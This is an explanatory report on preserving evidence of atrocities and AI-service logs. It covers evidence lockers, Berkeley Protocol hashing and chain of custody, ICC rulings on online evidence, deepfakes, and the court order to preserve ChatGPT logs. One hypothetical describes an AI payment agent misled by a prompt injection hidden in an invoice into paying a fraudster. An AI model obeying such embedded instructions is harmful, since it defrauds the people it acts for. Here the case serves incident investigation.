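On 12 May 2022, less than three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Democratic chairs of two US House committees and two subcommittees wrote to the heads of Meta, Twitter, YouTube and TikTok. The four were Carolyn Maloney, Gregory Meeks, Stephen Lynch and Bill Keating (House Oversight Committee, *Oversight and Foreign Affairs Committees Call on Social Media Companies*, 2022). They quoted a warning from *Digital Lockers* that investigators were "increasingly losing the race to identify and preserve information".

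The letter to TikTok that the House Oversight Committee (2022) published contains four requests. The company should preserve anything from Ukraine that might be evidence, for instance in renewable one-year periods. It should work with human rights investigators on a lawful way to archive and share the material, and explain how its automated systems remove content. It should also let users mark a post as possible evidence of a war crime.

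Such a marker could be useful because the person filming often knows things a classifier can't detect. Amre Metwally, who used to work on content policy at YouTube, proposed a similar idea, a common trust to which people in conflict zones could flag content on any platform. But supporters of an armed group could swamp the system by marking thousands of irrelevant videos, so investigators would still need to sort through the marked videos.

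The members' letter was a request that did not oblige the companies to preserve any videos, and it concerned only Ukraine. Two weeks later, Human Rights Watch's *When War Crimes Evidence Disappears* (2022) noted that companies had been receptive to calls for lockers but had not created any. By then, YouTube had reportedly removed 9,000 channels related to the war.

### Copying material before it disappears

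Independent archives preserve content without waiting for the companies to do so. The best known is Mnemonic's Syrian Archive. Archives for Yemen, Sudan and Ukraine followed it, as Kayyali (2022) describes in *Digital Memory, Evidence, and Social Media. Lessons Learned from Syria*. The Syrian Archive's staff identify journalists, medical groups, rescue workers and others who document the war, and use software to copy their posts. They then check the material and organise it by incident.

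By 2020 the Syrian Archive had built a database of what it found to be 212 chemical weapons attacks between 2012 and 2018, with 861 videos. Such a database can be much more useful than an unsorted collection of videos, because an investigator can compare several recordings of the same attack made by people who did not know each other.

Experience in Syria also made the archivists faster. *Ukraine May Mark A Turning Point in Documenting War Crimes* (Hendrix, 2022) reports that Mnemonic provided technical infrastructure to Ukrainian and international groups almost immediately after Russia launched its full-scale invasion. Eliot Higgins of Bellingcat told Hendrix that archiving material right away is the only safe approach, because users also delete their own posts and nobody can expect the companies to hand those over.

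White reports that some smaller groups save files on their own computers or upload them again to personal YouTube or Vimeo accounts. Others use Google Drive or the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. A group whose only spare copy is on another YouTube account could still lose it to YouTube's classifiers. Some groups cannot afford storage and keep only the links.

An archive can copy only what it finds before the content is removed. If it monitors a list of known sources, it will miss a shopkeeper who films one killing and never posts anything else. It also cannot collect private messages, IP addresses, or anything that software blocks at upload. Platforms also limit how much an archive can collect. Mnemonic's director, Hadi Al Khatib, asked Twitter for greater access to the accounts of people documenting the war in Ukraine. Twitter offered that kind of access to academic institutions but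 not to human rights groups.

Witnesses could avoid the platforms. The International Bar Association's eyeWitness to Atrocities app lets users anonymously record a video and send it, with its metadata, straight to a secure server. This is a good solution for trained activists, but someone running from an air strike is unlikely to install a new app, and White points out that most people will use the ones they already know.

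### Objections to lockers

An evidence locker would hold footage of people in extreme distress, most of whom never agreed to appear in it. The Berkeley Protocol, a guide to online investigations, recommends getting consent from the people involved in making the content, but investigators often can't because the uploader is anonymous, missing or dead. Anonymous witnesses may still be at risk, since the time and place of a recording may be enough to identify whoever made it.

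Supporters of lockers reply that a locker can preserve the data and restrict who sees it. Human Rights Watch cites a much more radical precedent from Guatemala, which decided in 2005, after national consultations, to open the archive of its former National Police. The archive held nearly five miles of documents and other records, including the names and photographs of people the police had arrested. Kate Doyle of the National Security Archive, an American research group, argued that a society's right to know its own history may outweigh an individual's privacy.

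The Guatemalan case supports keeping such records more than it supports opening them early. The newest arrest records were from 1997, whereas people in a video from a current war may still live among the men who attacked them. Restricting access protects these people better, but only as long as nobody breaks into the archive.

Viktor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, told Hendrix in 2022 that his office had seen organised attempts to hack websites that publish information on war crimes. An intruder could alter or destroy the evidence, but secretly copying a list of uploaders might do the most harm. Some investigators therefore keep their collections on computers that are not connected to the internet. Encrypting the files with split keys, so that no single person can open them, would add protection.

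A hostile state can also target the institution that runs the locker. Russia used its veto in the UN Security Council to block the renewal of the main body investigating chemical attacks in Syria. A locker that depended on such votes could lose its mandate when its work became inconvenient to a state with a veto. Human Rights Watch wants the locker based in a country where it can work without government interference. The United States is home to the platforms but is an awkward choice, because a locker there that served the ICC might violate American sanctions.

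Copyright is a lesser problem for a closed store than for a public one. Koenig mentions it as one reason companies hesitate, since the person who films a video normally owns the rights. White notes that some countries make exceptions for purposes such as law enforcement, but that nobody has settled the question in international criminal law. An evidence archive that shows a video only to a court does little harm to the owner's interests. An archive that publishes the same video might deprive a freelance journalist of income, so it would need permission more.

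Selective collection is harder to solve. Critics have long complained that the ICC focuses almost exclusively on Africa, and Majalla warns that lockers could likewise reflect the interests of Western backers. It recommends preserving content regardless of politics or geography. But Koenig's rule requires someone to choose the places and periods, and the congressional letters illustrate how politics might influence that choice, since members of Congress wrote to the companies about Ukraine after the wars in Yemen and Syria had already produced years of footage.

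Automated selection would also bias the evidence within each conflict. A locker filled by software that looks for blood would contain many videos of dead civilians but few of soldiers firing from a school. Judges may need both to decide whether an attack was lawful. The Commission for International Justice and Accountability, a private investigative group, deliberately collects evidence that helps suspects as well as evidence against them. A locker could hold both kinds if prosecutors, defence lawyers and local organisations could all ask for material to be kept.

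An evidence locker also risks becoming one more archive in a field that already has too many. In Ukraine, the prosecutor general, the president's office, the culture ministry and the ICC each opened or announced a separate portal for evidence. Rebecca Hamilton, a law professor and former member of the ICC prosecutor's staff, saw "a massive over-collection of material" without systems for using it. Witnesses who upload the same file in several places may complicate its chain of custody.

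Higgins proposed a central index that would let separate groups see what the others have. With such an index, Nick Waters would not have gone a year without the Yemeni air strike video, which another archive had held all along. The copies would also stay in different places, so one hack or office closure could not destroy them all. For material that archives can already reach, an index seems a better first step than a single large locker.

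Storage, security and staff cost money for as long as the locker exists. Koenig suggested that social media companies and some large governments pay into a permanent endowment, so that the archive would not depend on yearly grants. The budget would also have to cover psychological support. NCMEC has had a programme since 1999 to help its staff cope with what they see, and people who catalogue footage of executions would need something similar.

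### What existed by late 2026

The most detailed public commitment from a platform resulted from a video that Meta did not remove. It showed men, apparently Azerbaijani soldiers, beating and mocking Armenian prisoners of war. Meta normally prohibits content that identifies prisoners of war, but it considered this video newsworthy and left it on Facebook with a warning. In June 2023 the Oversight Board agreed with the decision and recommended that Meta develop a protocol for preserving evidence of atrocities and sharing it with competent authorities.

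The Board wanted the protocol to explain when Meta would start and stop preserving material, how long it would keep it, and how investigators could request it. It had made a related recommendation in the case about Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook. It also pointed out that Meta could help preserve evidence whether it removed a post or left it up. Preserving posts that break no rules matters because they can still disappear when their owners close their accounts.

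Meta's *Mistreatment of Armenian Prisoners of War Video* (2023) contains the company's reply from that August, in which it committed to "a consistent approach for retaining potential evidence of atrocity crimes", possibly including keeping some content longer than usual. Meta said it was in the final stages of developing this approach, but that it was implementing the recommendation only in part. It made no comparable commitment to share what it kept, citing legal, regulatory and privacy difficulties.

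The Board had separately asked Meta to publish the protocol. Meta promised the Board a confidential briefing and said it would look for opportunities to tell the public more. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* explains that the company must follow the Board's decisions on individual posts but not its recommendations. No public version of the protocol appears to exist.

Meta has good reason to keep some details secret. If it published the exact places and periods it covers, perpetrators could learn which footage not to post. But it could still publish the retention period and an address for requests. Without those, an investigator cannot tell whether a video Meta removed two years ago is still worth requesting, and outsiders cannot check whether Meta treats Sudan as carefully as Ukraine.

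Koenig wrote in Just Security's *Meta's Oversight Board Recommends Major Advance in International Accountability* in June 2023 that Meta could become a "critical first mover" if it carried out the Board's recommendation. She thought an international evidence locker was "likely still years off" because of unanswered questions about security, governance and access. Her center was working on a report about those questions with the International Bar Association and Oxford. The Oxford project also aimed to examine whether an international body could be empowered to compel technology companies to hand over content. Its website still listed the project as ongoing in November 2026.

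## The Berkeley Protocol: preserving online material so that courts can use it

Without an international evidence locker, investigators have to save online material themselves, and a court may ask years later how they did it. The Berkeley Protocol is a guide to doing this properly. The Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, developed it with the UN human rights office (OHCHR) after more than 150 consultations. OHCHR published an advance version, the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), and then the final edition (OHCHR, 2022), which is available in the six official UN languages.

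The Berkeley Protocol is meant for investigators, lawyers, archivists and analysts at international courts, national war crimes units, UN inquiries and human rights groups. It has no legal force, and a court can accept or reject evidence whether or not the investigator followed it. It does not recommend particular software, because tools change too quickly.

The Berkeley Protocol covers only open source information, meaning anything a member of the public can observe, buy or request without special legal status or unauthorised access. This includes a video on a public page, but not the copy that a platform keeps on its servers after removing the video.

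### Finding a video and deciding to save it

The Protocol divides an investigation into six phases: online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and investigative analysis. Investigators usually go through them more than once, since each discovery raises new questions, and they can change the order if they have a good reason.

In a hypothetical case, an investigator for a human rights group is looking into killings in a hill town that an armed group captured in February. During the online inquiry, she searches for the town's name in every relevant language and monitors a list of local accounts. She writes down what she knows, what she is assuming, and which search terms led her to useful material. She does not have to record every search result.

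An investigator's online findings will be incomplete in predictable ways. People without smartphones post less, and women who share a phone with male relatives may avoid discussing sexual violence on it. Search engines also rank results differently, so the Protocol recommends using several.

On 3 March she finds a 50-second video of gunmen shooting a prisoner beside a water tower. Before saving it, she makes a preliminary assessment of whether the video is relevant and seems reliable, whether the file is safe to download, what duties (such as protecting personal data) she would take on by holding it, and how likely it is to disappear. The Protocol notes that graphic material can be highly valuable as evidence and is also among the material platforms are most likely to remove. In such cases it advises investigators to save the best version they have at once and continue checking it afterwards.

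### What to capture

A screenshot may be enough for an investigator's own notes, but material that could become evidence needs a more thorough capture. The table applies OHCHR's list to the execution video.

| What to capture | In the example | How it may help later |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | The address of the video's page | A prosecutor can ask the platform about that exact post |
| Source code | The HTML code behind the page | It contains details that the visible page does not show |
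| Full-page capture | A screenshot with the date and time | The court can see the page as she saw it |
| Embedded media | The video file | The court can watch the footage |
| Embedded metadata | The upload time and the identifiers of the video and the uploader | The upload time gives a latest possible date for the filming |
| Context | The caption, comments and uploader's profile | A neighbour may have named the victim |
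| Collection data | Her name, her computer's IP address, any assumed identity she used, and the exact time | The defence can check how she made the copy |
| Hash | A fingerprint of each file | Anyone can detect a later change |

The Protocol describes the web address, source code and full-page capture as a minimum standard for evidence in court, and the whole list as best practice. That minimum is too low for a video, because an investigator who saved only those three things would have a picture of the page but no footage once the platform removed the post.

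She should download the video in its original format, or as close to it as she can, and note any conversion. She should also synchronise her computer's clock with a time server, since an incorrect clock would put the wrong time on everything she collects.

The file she downloads probably differs from the one the camera recorded. Platforms often convert uploads to a format that plays more easily, which can remove metadata such as the phone's location. If police later seize the gunman's phone, the hash of the original recording will not match that of her copy, even though both show the same killing. An expert would have to compare the footage instead.

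The Protocol's collection form has fields for a list of the hashes of all the captured files and for the hash of that list. Changing one character of a saved comment would change that file's hash, and editing the list to hide this would change the list's hash. Hash trees apply a similar idea to much larger collections.

### Keeping the evidence copy unchanged

After the capture, the investigator stores the files exactly as she collected them. The Protocol calls this the evidentiary copy, and nobody should edit it. Analysts use working copies, preferably on a separate storage system, so they can brighten a picture to read a road sign without changing the evidentiary copy.

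Chain of custody is the documented history of who held an item and what they did with it. Her group's record for the video might look like this:

| Date | Person | Action | Hash of the evidentiary copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March, year one | Investigator | Captures the page and video | Recorded |
| 3 March, year one | Archivist | Makes a working copy and two backups | Matches |
| 10 March, year one | Analyst | Brightens part of the working copy and saves it as a new file | Not affected |
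| June, year three | Archivist | Moves the evidentiary copy to new storage | Matches |
| May, year six | Archivist | Gives a copy to a prosecutor | Matches |

The record should also explain any deletion, including who deleted the file, when and why. The defence can ask about any gap in the record, though a gap does not necessarily make the video useless.

Stored files need attention for as long as the case might last. Disks fail, files become corrupted, and new computers may be unable to read old formats. The Protocol repeats IT experts' usual advice to keep at least three copies on at least two types of storage, with one copy in a different place. It also suggests regularly checking the hashes of a random sample of files. If a file has been corrupted, its hash will no longer match the recorded one, and the archivist can replace the file from a backup.

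### Defending the video after the original has gone

Suppose the platform removes the post two days after the investigator finds it. Five years later, a commander of the armed group is on trial, and his lawyer opens the web address in court and gets an error message. The lawyer suggests that the investigator's group made the video itself or edited it to make the killing look worse.

An expert computes the hash of the prosecution's file and compares it with the one from 3 March. SHA-256, a widely used cryptographic hash, has 2²⁵⁶ possible results, roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros, so an edited file has practically no chance of producing the same hash by accident. If the two hashes match, nobody has changed the file since the investigator computed its hash.

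This assumes that the recorded hash is trustworthy. Someone who edited the video could compute a new hash and rewrite the form. The investigator can rule this out by sending the hash on the day of capture to a body that her group does not control, such as a time-stamping service. She also needs to use a type of hash that is still secure. MD5, an older type, no longer is, because researchers can now construct two different files with the same hash, so the Protocol advises investigators to follow the current standard.

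The prosecution can use the screenshot, the source code and the investigator's testimony to show that the page existed. The Protocol warns people who collect online material that they may have to testify about their methods, and that someone must be able to explain any automated tool they used. If the platform still has its own copy or upload records, the prosecution may be able to obtain them as independent confirmation.

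The hash cannot show that the gunmen killed anyone. They could have staged the scene, or the uploader could have put a false caption on a video from another war. If the investigator had captured a fake, its hash would still match. Archivists call an item authentic if it has not changed since collection, but a court also wants to know whether it is what the prosecution claims.

The filming date is also uncertain. The time-stamped hash proves that the file existed on 3 March of the first year, but the gunmen could have filmed it that morning or ten years earlier.

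### Verifying the place and date

To answer those questions, the investigator has to verify the video. The Protocol divides verification into analysis of the source, the file and the content. She reads the uploader's earlier posts to see whether they seem to live in the town and whether they support one side. She looks for earlier copies online, although she can never be sure she has found the first, since people may have shared the video privately before anyone posted it. She also has the file examined for signs of editing.

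Then she compares the water tower and the hills behind it with satellite images to find where the camera stood, a technique called geolocation. To date the video, she looks at a collapsed roof in the background. A satellite image from 20 February shows the roof intact, so the gunmen must have filmed after that and before the upload on 3 March. The length of the shadows suggests the time of day. Working out a date or time from such clues is called chronolocation.

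She should leave identifying faces to a forensic expert. She should also keep the whole video, because a cut may hide what happened just before the shooting. The Asser Institute's *Assessment of digital evidence* lists a European human rights case, *Ciorap v. Moldova (No. 5)*, that involved a failure to obtain the original video of alleged ill-treatment and a copy that was incomplete and possibly manipulated.

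In the final phase, investigative analysis, she works out what the video contributes to the case. It is strong evidence of the killing itself, which lawyers call crime-based evidence. To convict the commander, prosecutors also need linkage evidence, such as an order or proof that he controlled the gunmen. The video contains neither, so she begins a new search for the unit's other online posts.

### How the ICC weighs online evidence

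Judges at the International Criminal Court consider whether evidence is relevant, how much it helps to prove or disprove a disputed fact (its probative value), and whether using it would make the trial unfair. The execution video is clearly relevant to whether the killing happened, but it has much less probative value on whether the commander ordered it. The trial might also be unfair if the prosecutor relied heavily on the video and the defence could not question whoever filmed it. Judges may exclude evidence that investigators obtained by violating someone's privacy.

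The court usually lets both sides submit their evidence and leaves questions of admissibility until the end of the trial. McDermott, Hausknecht and Liefgreen (2026) point out in *New evidence, new challenges* that the parties therefore learn little about what the judges thought of an item until the judgment, and sometimes not even then. Archivists may also wait years as a result to find out whether their methods were good enough.

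The court's early cases offered little guidance. The videos in the al-Werfalli case never reached trial, and Ahmad al-Mahdi pleaded guilty to destroying cultural sites in Mali, so nobody contested the videos of the destruction.

In a 2024 judgment in another Malian case, Al Hassan, the judges found several videos reliable even though the defence challenged them and nobody had formally authenticated them. A witness had recognised some of the locations, and a geolocation expert had independently identified the same likely places. Another expert had examined the metadata to see when the files were modified, and authenticated videos showed similar scenes. These checks are close to those the Protocol recommends.

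The most detailed ruling on social media evidence came on 24 July 2025, when the court convicted Alfred Yekatom and Patrice-Edouard Ngaïssona of crimes in the Central African Republic. According to Irving and Rewald (2025), in *Digital Evidence Before the ICC*, the case included about 943 Facebook-related items, including private messages and screenshots of posts. Facebook had supplied the data through the Irish authorities. The judges saw no reason to doubt that it was genuine, and dismissed the defence's suggestions of tampering as speculation. *The Trial Judgment in Yekatom and Ngaïssona* (Heinze, 2025) notes that they did not require a Facebook employee to testify.

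However, the judges held that even genuine Facebook messages had little probative value without testimony from someone who wrote them, took part in the exchange or otherwise knew about their contents. Facebook's records could not by themselves establish who had written a post, and an IP address could not prove where the person was. Finding a witness who can explain a post may therefore be as useful to an investigator as capturing it perfectly.

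The judges also tolerated technical errors. Some of Ngaïssona's emails had inconsistent formatting and incorrect time stamps, but the judges did not think this undermined the whole collection. Heinze worries that assessing evidence as a whole in this way can become a "black box" in which the defence cannot tell which weaknesses mattered. This is a serious concern for the accused. Clear custody records would help because they at least give the defence something specific to challenge.

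The ruling is less reassuring for groups that save their own copies. Facebook supplied its data through official channels, whereas a human rights group has to rely on its own records and testimony to show where a video came from.

Later in 2025, in the trial of the Sudanese militia leader Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, the judges declined to rely on a Facebook expert's evidence because lawyers had not properly introduced the material they showed the expert during cross-examination.

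In the latest decision, made in September, ICC judges refused a defence request to require expert reports for the prosecution's digital evidence against Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines. They said that this could cause "needless delay", according to Millenas's *ICC rejects Duterte bid on digital evidence* (2026). AFP's *Duterte rejects crimes against humanity charges at landmark ICC trial* (2026) reports that the trial opened on 30 November and that Duterte pleaded not guilty. The judges have yet to decide how much the digital evidence proves.

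### AI-generated video and false claims of fakery

AI has made it much easier to produce a convincing video of something that never happened. Opinio Juris' *Lessons from and for Syria* (2025) describes a video that supposedly showed underground cells in Saydnaya, a notorious Syrian prison, and turned out to be AI-generated. An investigator could have archived that video carefully and kept a complete chain of custody without detecting that it was fake.

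People can also dismiss genuine footage as fake. Chesney and Citron, two American law professors, called this the "liar's dividend" in 2019. An accused commander may not need to prove that a video is fake if he can persuade judges that nobody can tell real footage from fake any more. Prosecutors may also hesitate to use footage that has lost its metadata, as most social media footage has.

The ICC has so far resisted this argument. In the Yekatom and Ngaïssona case, the defence wanted the judges to presume that every Facebook message was misinformation unless someone proved otherwise. The judges refused and assessed the messages case by case. In 2022, the European Court of Human Rights took a similar view in a case that Ukraine and the Netherlands brought against Russia. Russia objected to a photograph that existed in two versions, but the difference had a convincing explanation. The court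 found that pointing to "potential" fakery fell well short of proving it.

McDermott and colleagues interviewed 12 current or recently retired ICC judges between October 2022 and March 2025. Most did not expect deepfakes, meaning realistic AI-generated or AI-altered recordings, to transform their work. One said judges need a reasonable basis for believing that someone has tampered with a video, and would not discard it just because a lawyer called it a deepfake. The judges disagreed about who should have to prove that a video is authentic. One thought the side presenting it should always do so, while another thought this would waste time when the other side had not questioned it.

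Their confidence deserves some caution. Three of the judges had not heard the word "deepfake" before the study, and two of them learned it from the study's paperwork. The interviewers reassured one judge that it would be rather difficult to make a convincing deepfake of the kind of video seen in war crimes trials, especially one that could withstand expert analysis. AI video generators have improved since then. A fake would still have to match satellite images, the weather and what witnesses remember, but a forger can look up much of this information.

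Preserving a video early provides a defence against claims that it was generated by AI, and that defence will not weaken as AI improves. If an archive can prove that it held a video in 2014, nobody can plausibly claim that it was made with a 2026 video generator. One of the judges made a similar point about phone videos from Timbuktu, recorded before the technology existed. The argument depends on a trustworthy date, which is another reason to deposit hashes with an independent body at the time of capture.

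### Cameras that sign their recordings

Provenance standards are designed to document a recording from the moment of filming. The best known comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. Some cameras and phones can apply it by attaching a record of how they made the file, including a hash of the file, and signing that record with a secret digital key. Editing software can add signed entries for later changes. Anyone can then check whether the file still matches its record and whose key signed the record.

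If a witness had filmed the execution with such a phone, the investigator could show that the file had not changed since the phone recorded it, not just since she found it online. But the signature would not prove that the killing was real, because the gunmen could have staged it or someone could have used the phone to film a screen playing an AI-generated video.

The larger problem is that most witnesses will not have a signed recording. McDermott and colleagues expect phones with built-in verification to cost more, which would exclude many people in war zones. They also expect most important footage to come from ordinary phone cameras for many years, not from specialised apps such as eyeWitness to Atrocities. Platforms and messaging apps can also strip the C2PA record from a file when someone shares it. Courts should treat a valid record as useful support, but should not hold its absence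 against a video. Otherwise the standard would strengthen the liar's dividend by making it easier to dismiss real footage as fake when the person filming could not afford the right phone.

### Saving too little and saving too much

The Protocol mentions social media companies as potential readers that can play a key role in preserving data, but it does not bind them, so it cannot make a platform keep a copy of a video it removes, reveal who uploaded it or warn an archive before deleting it. Some of the Protocol's techniques also break platforms' rules. Investigators may need to use assumed identities to browse safely, or software that copies many posts at once, and a platform can close their accounts for either.

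Nor can anyone collect a video they cannot access. This excludes videos that software blocks at upload and, in practice, those removed in less than a minute, as three of the four in the BBC's Instagram test were.

In ICC Forum's *The OTP and ICC Can Take Advantage of Open Source Evidence*, Jay Aronson and Enrique Piracés, who advised the ICC on technology, argue that without agreements with the platforms, investigators must save material as soon as possible after it appears. The obvious way to do this is to copy everything automatically. Aronson and Piracés acknowledge that people who save material before they know what they will need tend to keep too much or too little.

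Collecting too much material can endanger the people who appear in it. Under the Protocol, collecting items one by one is preferable, partly because investigators who collect in bulk may not know what they have, but automated bulk collection is acceptable in some cases. An archive of a town's posts could include the face of a woman who gave food to wounded rebels, or the profile of a man who filmed an execution. Once the original posts have disappeared, the archive may be the easiest place to find these people.

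A trial can also expose people. Prosecutors must give the defence relevant material from their investigation, including anything that might help the accused, and a court may refuse to keep a witness's identity secret. Large collections also make this duty to share material harder to fulfil. One ICC judge imagined an organisation that received 15,000 videos and passed 1,000 to the prosecutor. The defence would then demand to see the rest. The request would be fair, because they might include one that clears the accused, but a small defence team could not watch them all.

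Automated copying is often the only realistic way to preserve footage that a platform is likely to remove within minutes. An archive can limit the risk by copying from a chosen list of sources, restricting who can open the files, and deleting irrelevant personal material after review while keeping a record of what it deleted.

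## How logs of AI systems are kept, deleted and fought over

An investigator who finds a public video can copy it following the Berkeley Protocol. But a conversation with an AI system is usually private, so unless the user keeps a copy, the only record is the company's log. The company largely decides what to log and when to delete it.

### What an AI service can record

A hypothetical small construction firm pays its invoices using an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with software tools. In March the agent sends €40,000 to a fraudster. The firm finds out in June, when the real supplier asks to be paid.

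| Record | In the example | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | "Pay this month's invoices", plus the firm's standing instructions | What did people ask for? |
| Tool calls and their results | The invoice the agent opened and the transfer it made | What did the agent read and do? |
| Reasoning trace | A line noting that the supplier's bank details have changed | Did the agent register a problem before it went ahead? |
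| Output | "All invoices paid" | What did the firm see? |
| Safety flags | A score from software that looks for hidden instructions | Did the provider have a warning? |
| Model version | The exact release in use that day | Which model should an investigator test? |
| Settings | A rule on whether large payments need human approval | Could someone have stopped the payment? |

Suppose the fraudster had hidden in the invoice an instruction to use a new account number. Security researchers call this prompt injection. An investigator with only the prompt and the output would see a reasonable request and a reassuring answer, because the hidden instruction would appear only in the tool results.

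In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan propose a method for investigating what caused an incident. They distinguish three kinds of cause: factors in the system itself, such as its training data; factors in its surroundings, such as a prompt injection; and cognitive failures, such as misunderstanding a request. They argue that investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used to tell these causes apart. Public incident reports usually lack the most useful material, such as reasoning traces, because it is sensitive.

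A reasoning trace can leave out something that affected the model's answer, so a trace that never mentions the new bank details would not prove that they had no effect.

### How long the companies keep these records

OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) sets out the company's normal retention periods. OpenAI keeps data longer when it has legal or security reasons to do so.

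| OpenAI service | Normal retention |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | The customer's administrators decide; deleted chats go within 30 days |
| API, through which businesses build their own products | 30 days in OpenAI's logs |
| API with a zero-retention agreement | OpenAI never logs the prompts or answers |

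Anthropic and Google kept conversations for more varied periods in late 2025. When a consumer deleted a conversation, Anthropic erased it within 30 days, but it could keep conversations for up to five years if the user allowed training on them. If it flagged a conversation for breaking its rules, it could keep the text for up to two years and the scores from its safety software for up to seven. Google kept chats with its Gemini assistant for 18 months by default and temporary chats for up to 72 hours. It kept chats that human reviewers had read for up to three years, even if the user deleted them. Both companies also offered zero-retention arrangements to some business customers.

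Two to seven years after a conversation, an investigator might find that Anthropic's software had given it a high risk score, but not what the conversation was about.

If the building firm's agent ran on OpenAI's API, OpenAI would normally have deleted the March log in April, two months before anyone knew about the fraud. The firm would have to rely on its own records and its bank's. If the firm had a zero-retention agreement, OpenAI would have had no log to preserve, even if it had received a preservation order on the day of the payment.

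### Why companies delete logs

Privacy is the most obvious reason to delete chatbot logs. People discuss illnesses, marriages and legal problems with chatbots, and paste in other people's letters. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, told Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company should not retain data longer than it needs to. He also thought a company that really cared about privacy would collect less to begin with.

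Stored conversations are also a target for thieves. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes the company as one of the most targeted organisations in the world, and lists passwords and payment information among what people entrust to it. OpenAI plans to encrypt messages on the user's device so that even the company cannot read them. This would protect users, but a preservation order might then save only files that nobody except the user could open.

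Some logs contain dangerous information. If a chatbot explains how to make a weapon, the log contains both the instructions and the best evidence of who asked for them. A company has good reason to keep such a log away from most of its staff, but deleting it would destroy the evidence.

These are strong reasons for deleting ordinary conversations quickly, but they are weaker for the few that a company has already flagged as serious misuse, because someone is much more likely to need those records.

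### The order to preserve ChatGPT's logs

The longest public dispute over AI logs began as a copyright case on 27 December 2023, when The New York Times sued OpenAI. The newspaper alleged that OpenAI had copied millions of Times articles to train its models and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduced them. OpenAI argues that training on the articles was fair use, which American copyright law permits. Several other news publishers brought similar cases, and a federal court in New York is handling them together.

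The logs matter because they could show how often ChatGPT gave users the publishers' text. In January 2025 the publishers asked Magistrate Judge Ona Wang to make OpenAI preserve them. She refused to order "wholesale preservation", but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted to delete. OpenAI objected to preserving everything, citing privacy laws around the world.

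Four months later OpenAI still had not said whether it would take such steps without an order, and the publishers had given Wang evidence that the number of deleted conversations was significant. On 13 May 2025 *Order* (Wang, 2025) directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even when a user asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

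OpenAI immediately asked Wang to reconsider, arguing in its letter that the order would make it disregard its legal, contractual and ethical commitments to hundreds of millions of people (OpenAI, 2025). Wang refused within days but left open the possibility of revisiting the question once she had more information. She later clarified that the order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise. It also did not affect data under zero-retention agreements.

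OpenAI then appealed to District Judge Sidney Stein, who rejected its objections on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it was a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

If users delete conversations that reproduce news articles more often than other conversations, the deletions could distort the evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 of 100,000 ChatGPT conversations (1%) reproduce an article, and that users delete half of those 1,000 but only 10% of the other 99,000. That leaves 500 conversations with an article and 89,100 without, so the share falls to about 0.56%. An expert who studied only the surviving conversations would underestimate the original share by almost half. A larger sample would not help, since it would come from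 the same surviving conversations.

If users deleted infringing and non-infringing conversations equally often, the infringing share of the remaining logs would not change. Nobody has shown publicly that infringing users delete more, and a person who uses a chatbot to get around a paywall may never think about the log again. The only way to find out is to look at some of the conversations users deleted, which is impossible once they are permanently erased.

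The order also weakened users' privacy. For months, OpenAI had to keep conversations that people had deliberately deleted, although almost none of those people were involved in the lawsuit. OpenAI stored the conversations separately under a legal hold, and only a small, audited legal and security team could access them.

The two sides eventually agreed to end OpenAI's general duty to preserve new logs. Wang approved the agreement on 9 October 2025, according to *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, 2025). The duty ended as of 26 September, but OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to continue preserving data from certain listed accounts.

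OpenAI says the data it still holds dates from April to September 2025. The April start presumably reflects its 30-day deletion period, since chats that users deleted in mid-April would still have been on its servers when the order came. The order, which Wang issued 503 days after the Times sued, could not recover anything OpenAI had already deleted. If OpenAI followed its normal policy for API logs until then, only those from the previous 30 days would have been left to save.

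### Twenty million conversations

The publishers had to negotiate separately for access to the preserved logs. According to OpenAI, the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The publishers later asked for a sample of 120 million from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered 20 million, with names, passwords and other identifying details removed. The publishers accepted this but reserved the right to ask for more.

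OpenAI then declined to hand over the whole sample. It proposed to search the sample for conversations that might contain the publishers' articles and hand over only those, or to provide summary data on how people had used ChatGPT. The publishers rejected both proposals. A targeted search would have exposed far fewer private conversations, but the publishers would have had to trust the company they were suing to find the evidence against it.

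In November 2025 Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million logs. She pointed to a California case in which Anthropic had agreed to provide a sample of five million records. OpenAI took its objection to Stein. In December OpenAI (2025) extended the objection to cover another order, which required it to give the same logs to a group of authors also suing it.

On 5 January 2026, Stein upheld Wang's rulings. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that he found she had adequately balanced users' privacy against the relevance of the logs. The protections important to him were the reduced size of the sample, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting what the publishers could do with the material. He also noted that users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI, unlike people whose telephone calls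 the police had secretly recorded.

This reasoning should only partly reassure users, because removing a name does not hide the identity of someone who describes an unusual illness in a small town. But only the publishers' outside lawyers and consultants could see the logs, so the risk was much smaller than if they had been published.

### The sanctions motion

By then OpenAI had produced the sample, on 15 December 2025, with more than 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool, roughly a thousand per conversation. According to the publishers, Wang called the redactions "mind boggling" and the data "unusable" at a hearing in January. OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence.

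In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, created before there was a filter against reproducing articles and books. She put off deciding an earlier request for sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

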